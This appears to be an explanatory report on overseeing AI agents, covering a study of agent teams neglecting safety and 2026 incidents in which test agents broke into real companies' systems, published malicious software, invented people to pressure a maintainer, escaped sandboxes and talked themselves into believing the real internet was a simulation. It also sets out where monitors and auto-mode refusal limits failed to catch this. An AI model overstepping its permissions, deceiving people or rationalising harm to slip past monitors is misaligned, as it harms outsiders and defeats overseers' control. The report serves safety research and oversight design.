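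Anthropic reviews a handoff between agents at both ends. Before the second agent starts, the reviewer compares its task with the original request and can refuse the handoff. If the request was to "pay the invoice" and the task is to "settle the account", this is the best time to notice that the task goes further, because the reviewer can still see both instructions. The second agent's tool calls then go through the same kind of review as the first agent's.

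When the second agent finishes, the reviewer examines its full history of actions, since a prompt injection may have hijacked the agent partway through. If something looks wrong, the software adds a warning to the results but still returns them to the first agent. The warning may stop the first agent from relying on a false report, but it can't undo actions the second agent has already taken, such as making a payment. Newer versions of Claude Code also review each message between agents before delivering it.

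These checks establish whether each agent had permission for its part of the job, but not whether anyone is looking after the whole job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

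The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to decide which to favour. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The teams, each with one manager and eight programmers, favoured safety less than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the weakest two.

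A model's large gap on one task doesn't help much in predicting its gap on another. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

Review didn't reliably close these gaps. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three setups with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but it didn't help reliably across both tasks.

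In the most dependable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone, and one programmer was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. This brought teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, whichever model they used. On the recommender task, it brought them roughly back to that level, except with Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained.

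Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group may fail to help in an emergency. Agents in a team were less likely than agents working alone to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer of its failures. When they noticed one, they were more likely to leave it to somebody else. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams on average across the models. After the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

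The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. A Claude model judged from the transcripts whether the agents had done these things. It had to support its judgements with quotations, but it knew how each run had turned out. On the recommender task, the same behaviour consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the agents were also Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

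The firm could have the same problem if one agent read invoices, another made payments and a third kept the accounts. The reviewer might correctly approve every handoff even though no agent had checked whether Harlow Print had already been paid. Making one agent responsible for the whole process would help, but that agent would need permission to intervene in the others' work. Srinivasan and colleagues note that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that goes beyond it can also cause harm.

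## The agent's judgement of what it may do

An agent can keep to its task only if it knows the task's limits. Before the invoice assistant proposes a payment, it has decided which supplier the manager meant, whether the instruction covers this payment, and whether the payment will involve real money. Every tool call depends on these judgements, but a monitor that examines calls cannot detect them directly because they produce no calls themselves.

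Suppose a firm tests a new assistant on a practice copy of its accounts and tells it that no payment will reach a bank, but somebody has forgotten to disconnect the real bank. The assistant then sends real money to other companies. A bookkeeper would probably stop when one of those companies wrote to acknowledge a payment. In the summer of 2026, AI companies found that their agents could see much stronger evidence than this that their actions had real effects, and still continue.

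### Seven runs with the internet left open

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In these tests, an agent gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. Anthropic had told the agents each time that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. Nobody had told the agents which systems were off limits. As is usual in these tests, the models were running without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products.

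The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it wrongly concluded | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company was part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was a simulation | The session ran out of time |
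| An internal research model | The internet was a sealed copy, and nearby machines were targets for other contestants | The model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A stranger's machine was part of the exercise | The model used up its allowance of text |

Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in August among transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

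### Mistaking a stranger for the target

Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the right machine without finding the hidden text. It then looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. The model recognised that the company was real, but assumed it had agreed to take part because the names were so similar and its website could be reached from inside the exercise. The model downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

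This is a more serious version of paying Harlow Printing Supplies for Harlow Print's invoice. In both cases, the agent treats a familiar name and a working connection as permission, although a working connection shows only that nobody has blocked it.

Anthropic later interrupted copies of the run to question the model. In 89% of cases it answered that the company was real, and in 75% it answered that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had granted this authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover this. But when they replayed key moments without asking anything, the model raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of cases.

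The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake after trying to stop. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognized that it could no longer finish, and used a command for abandoning the task. The command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine. Anthropic finds this incident less worrying than the other three because the model tried to stop. The incident also shows that an operator who wants an agent to know when to stop has to give it a working way to do so.

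### Deciding that nothing is real

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a run in which Mythos 5 reached the internet early on and decided to publish malicious software in a public library that programmers use. The model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Fifteen outside systems installed the software. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to enter the company's database.

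The model had plenty of evidence that all this was real. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, by itself, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, and they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognized only three results, about 1%, as real. It described most of the others as part of the simulation. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its software, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

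The model could read the evidence correctly, but the preceding conversation led it to read the same evidence differently. The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the software, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero. It rose again to about 40% after the software running the agent condensed the earlier conversation for the second time to save space, perhaps because some of the accumulated argument was lost. If that guess is right, operators have a reason to have a fresh copy of the model check the facts on a long job.

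The internal research model made more effort to find out whether the internet was real, running experiments after the test environment shut down its target. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica, though a separate copy of the model judged that 66% of the same evidence pointed to the real internet. The research model then broke into a stranger's system, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

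### Taking silence, or another agent, for permission

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world.

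Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. At least one of these actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and in 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used.

AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a fault in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI notes that agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so the fault explains only some of the behaviour.

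During a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, an OpenAI agent treated another agent's message as authorisation to continue. The agents were looking for the answers to a hacking test and reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agent had paused, reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems because nobody had asked for that. It continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents that read the same messages refused to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical".

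A reviewer that checks handoffs between agents might have caught that exchange, but only if it could see the messages. The agents were supposed to work separately, and they communicated through a channel OpenAI never meant to provide.

An agent can also follow the wrong instruction when nobody is trying to mislead it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal agent that was working on a public programming contest and was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The contest's rules asked entrants to post their work on a public website, so the agent bypassed its sandbox and posted its results there. The organisers had written those rules for ordinary entrants, but the agent gave them more weight than its user's instruction.

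### What changes an agent's mind

Anthropic used a method called resampling to find out what had caused the harmful actions. The researchers took a transcript up to a chosen point, changed something in it, had the model continue many times, and counted how often it took the harmful action.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the internet was real | Said the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but went ahead about 45% of the time either way |
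| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the task's limits just before the action | Stopped 90% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted against the company 67% of the time instead of 69% |
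| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | Acted against it 23% of the time, nearly always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted against it |

The two models needed different information. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more proof did not change its behaviour, but a clear refusal of permission did. Better evidence made Mythos 5 more willing to admit that its target might be real, but this had little effect on its behaviour. Seeing the model consider the risk should therefore not have reassured a reviewer.

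The most useful result for operators is probably that the reminder lost more than half its effect over three turns, a tiny part of a run with more than 1,800 actions. OpenAI similarly found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, though training improved this. A manager who tells the assistant on Monday morning not to pay new suppliers therefore can't rely on it to follow that instruction by the afternoon. Software could repeat the instruction before every payment, or a runtime monitor could enforce it without relying on the model's memory.

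How the operator words a limit also matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If an agent is told it has no access and then finds that it does, it can easily explain the contradiction by concluding that it is in a simulation. The instruction still applies if the internet is on. Similarly, the firm with the practice accounts should tell its assistant to pay only the invented suppliers on a list, instead of telling it that the payments aren't real.

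Resampling also made the research model's decision to stop look less impressive. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model had stopped, it stopped within the next ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the run, the model would need about 120 more actions to reach an even chance of stopping (1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49). If the chances weren't independent, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

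But the same model would readily give up when it had permission to stop. The researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a good reason for thinking that a fault had made the task impossible. Starting from the point where its target disappeared, it abandoned the task every time within four turns. Starting from a later point, when it had already been questioning whether the internet was real, it did so only 40% of the time within ten turns. Permission to stop works better before the agent has put effort into an alternative.

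These experiments have limits. The researchers couldn't reproduce the original environment exactly, and a model that continues from a transcript full of hacking may keep hacking partly because of the transcript itself.

### Repeating the tests with other models

Anthropic therefore also built simulated tests that start from the beginning. In one, the agent gets a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the stated limits, onto a simulated internet. In another, the agent does ordinary programming, data or maintenance work that it can't finish without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it.

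| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking test | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A severely harmful action here means something like faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

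The figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic presents as an improvement, are clearly better than those for Mythos 5. But in the hacking test, both models did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The first column is therefore better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that progress has been steady. The sandbox results show a clearer trend, since the three newest models in the table have the lowest rates.

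The absolute rates are hard to interpret. Another model ran each test and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. In the hacking test, the models also took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly concluded that the situation was in some way fake. In about a quarter of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people on them were bots or actors.

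This makes test results hard to interpret. A model that behaves badly only in simulations is harmless as long as it can tell a simulation from the real thing, but the incidents showed that these models sometimes can't. Similarly, if an assistant oversteps its permissions in a firm's trial with practice accounts and explains that the money isn't real, the manager learns little about what it would do with real money, but has good reason to be cautious about giving it access to real accounts.

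### Whether an agent's reasons can vouch for its actions

Many of these findings depend on what the models wrote while they worked, and Anthropic at first relied too heavily on such writing. In July, it reported that Claude had believed the systems it attacked were part of the exercise. The company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model decided to stop, but warned that three incidents were too few to support a conclusion.

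By the end of August, Anthropic had also named two failures of the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The written reasoning hadn't changed between July and September, but the researchers had tested it against other evidence.

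Some of that evidence came from asking the same question in different ways. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. This modest difference suggests that the model's answers depended partly on who it thought would see them.

Its answers also changed under pressure. At one point, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing in that case, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2% to fit what it was already doing. When the researchers pressed it in this way in cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time. Most managers would want a payment held until someone had checked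 it if a bookkeeper said there was a one-in-twenty chance that it was going to a stranger.

The researchers also used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent things. The work did not establish that Mythos 5 was consciously lying. It may have sincerely believed what it said, but for bad reasons.

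For an operator, the difference between a lie and a convenient mistake matters less than it seems, because neither makes the action safe. An agent's explanation is still useful because somebody can check it. If the assistant says that the manager approved a late fee, software can look for the manager's message approving it. Asking who granted the permission, as in the question that made Opus 4.7 concede, is useful for the same reason, since an honest answer would include a person and a message to check. The claim "It's only a simulation" is harder to check from inside the conversation, but whoever set up the bank connection can check it easily.

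### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic ran several of its existing checks over the transcripts of the first three incidents. Auto mode's reviewer, which doesn't read the agent's prose, would have blocked many of the actions in two of the incidents. Another check was an offline monitor, a model that examines transcripts afterwards, including the agent's written reasoning.

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
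|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% without the model's reasoning |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have flagged the incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it |

The offline monitor also accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. It did far better when the reasoning was removed and it saw only the instructions, the tool calls and their results. In the research model's case, the reasoning helped, because it was hard to tell from the actions alone that anyone had been harmed. Reading an agent's reasoning can therefore help or hinder a monitor, and nobody knows in advance which it will do. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though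 this would produce more false alarms.

OpenAI has found that monitoring a model's reasoning works far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because reasoning is very informative when a model openly plans to cheat but misleading when the model has convinced itself of a false account of the facts.

The reviewer's low score on the research model has a simpler cause. Anthropic thinks the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, and auto mode was instructed to allow the intended activities of such an exercise. A reviewer that accepts the agent's premise will approve whatever follows from it. Similarly, a reviewer told by the firm about the practice accounts would see nothing wrong with a large payment from them.

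Auto mode brings in a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in total, so even a low refusal rate can eventually reach the limit. If refusals fell at random, a 66% refusal rate would produce three in a row after about 7 actions on average. At 7%, three in a row would take more than 3,000 actions, but the twentieth refusal would come after about 290, well within the research model's run of more than 1,300. These figures are only a rough guide, because in practice refusals come in clusters and the agent changes course after them. By the 290th action, the agent may already have done a good deal of damage.

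Anthropic's filters against hacking would have blocked all three incidents, but the instructions for the exercise would have triggered the filters before the agent had done anything, so Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests. It has since built monitors that stop a run when an agent probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and says they reliably catch these incidents. Because the monitors check a fact about the network, they don't depend on what the agent believes about its surroundings.

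### When training punishes the wrong thing

OpenAI warned in March 2025 that a model trained under strong pressure to keep bad reasoning out of its notes may learn to hide its intentions and continue misbehaving. Anyone who judged the model by its notes would then think the training had worked.

Anthropic, a leading developer, works hard to avoid training on its models' reasoning but has done so by accident in a fraction of its runs. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations and froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026, partly to fix them. A firm that rents a model cannot check whether the model's developer has made the same mistake.

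OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* is somewhat reassuring, because a model that can't easily control what it writes while thinking will find it hard to plan in secret. This protects well against deliberate concealment, but it wouldn't have helped with Mythos 5, which wrote out its bad argument in full and convinced a monitor with it.

### What OpenAI found among its own agents

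Most work by agents is more mundane than a hacking test, and OpenAI has the largest published record of monitoring it. Months of monitoring produced about 1,000 moderate alerts. It mostly found agents that were too eager to get round a restriction and finish the job, and it found no sign of sabotage or scheming. For example, some agents tried to upload files to the public internet. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, and others they hadn't. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so this result provides little evidence about well-hidden misbehaviour.

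The agent that entered the programming contest was a newer kind, built to work for days. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. While use of the model was paused, OpenAI replayed situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the agent noticed that something it had been using was gone, began looking through its owner's other machines, and then tried some belonging to colleagues, without a good reason. OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the weeks since.

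The next day, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The monitors that read agents' reasoning had not been running on the tests involved. OpenAI has since calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the next incident will be a harder test.

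An internal team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It also requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several further layers of oversight, including probes of a model's internal activity, automated investigators and human responders.

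### How far the incidents apply to ordinary agents

The developers have good reasons to doubt the most alarming interpretation of these events. The agents had been told to break into computers, and their developers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent it. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out an attack. OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure in the same tests more than a hundredfold.

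The developers also did not find agents pursuing aims of their own. OpenAI (2026) described its agents as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. In AISI's case, however, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody publicly questioned the malicious code, and one agent offered to collaborate with others. AISI still concludes that the agents were trying to complete their task, but says it can't yet be certain when they understood that their actions were real.

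Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts also suggests that incidents this serious are rare. But the search began with signs of internet access, so it might have missed an agent that misjudged its permission on an ordinary company network. The sandbox test is a better guide to that danger because it involved no hacking exercise. When crossing a boundary was the only way to finish, five of the eight models tried to cross it in more than a third of the runs.

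Impossible tasks are common in ordinary work too. A supplier closes an account, a file goes missing or a password expires, and the agent has to decide whether its instructions allow another method. During the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed in their unauthorised messages were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that an exercise is solvable before starting it. A firm can't do this for every invoice, but it can tell the agent to report back when the usual method fails, and not treat such a report as poor performance.

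Developers can also train an agent to accept failure when it can't complete a task legitimately. Anthropic has tasks that reward only this, but it left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. A version of the model trained with more such tasks scored 2.8 on average for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. By contrast, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, and it attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models tested did so.

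These results make it more likely that the developers can fix this failure, because an agent that is only trying to finish its task should respond to clearer limits and a reward for stopping. An agent with hidden aims might instead learn to stop only when it thinks someone is checking.
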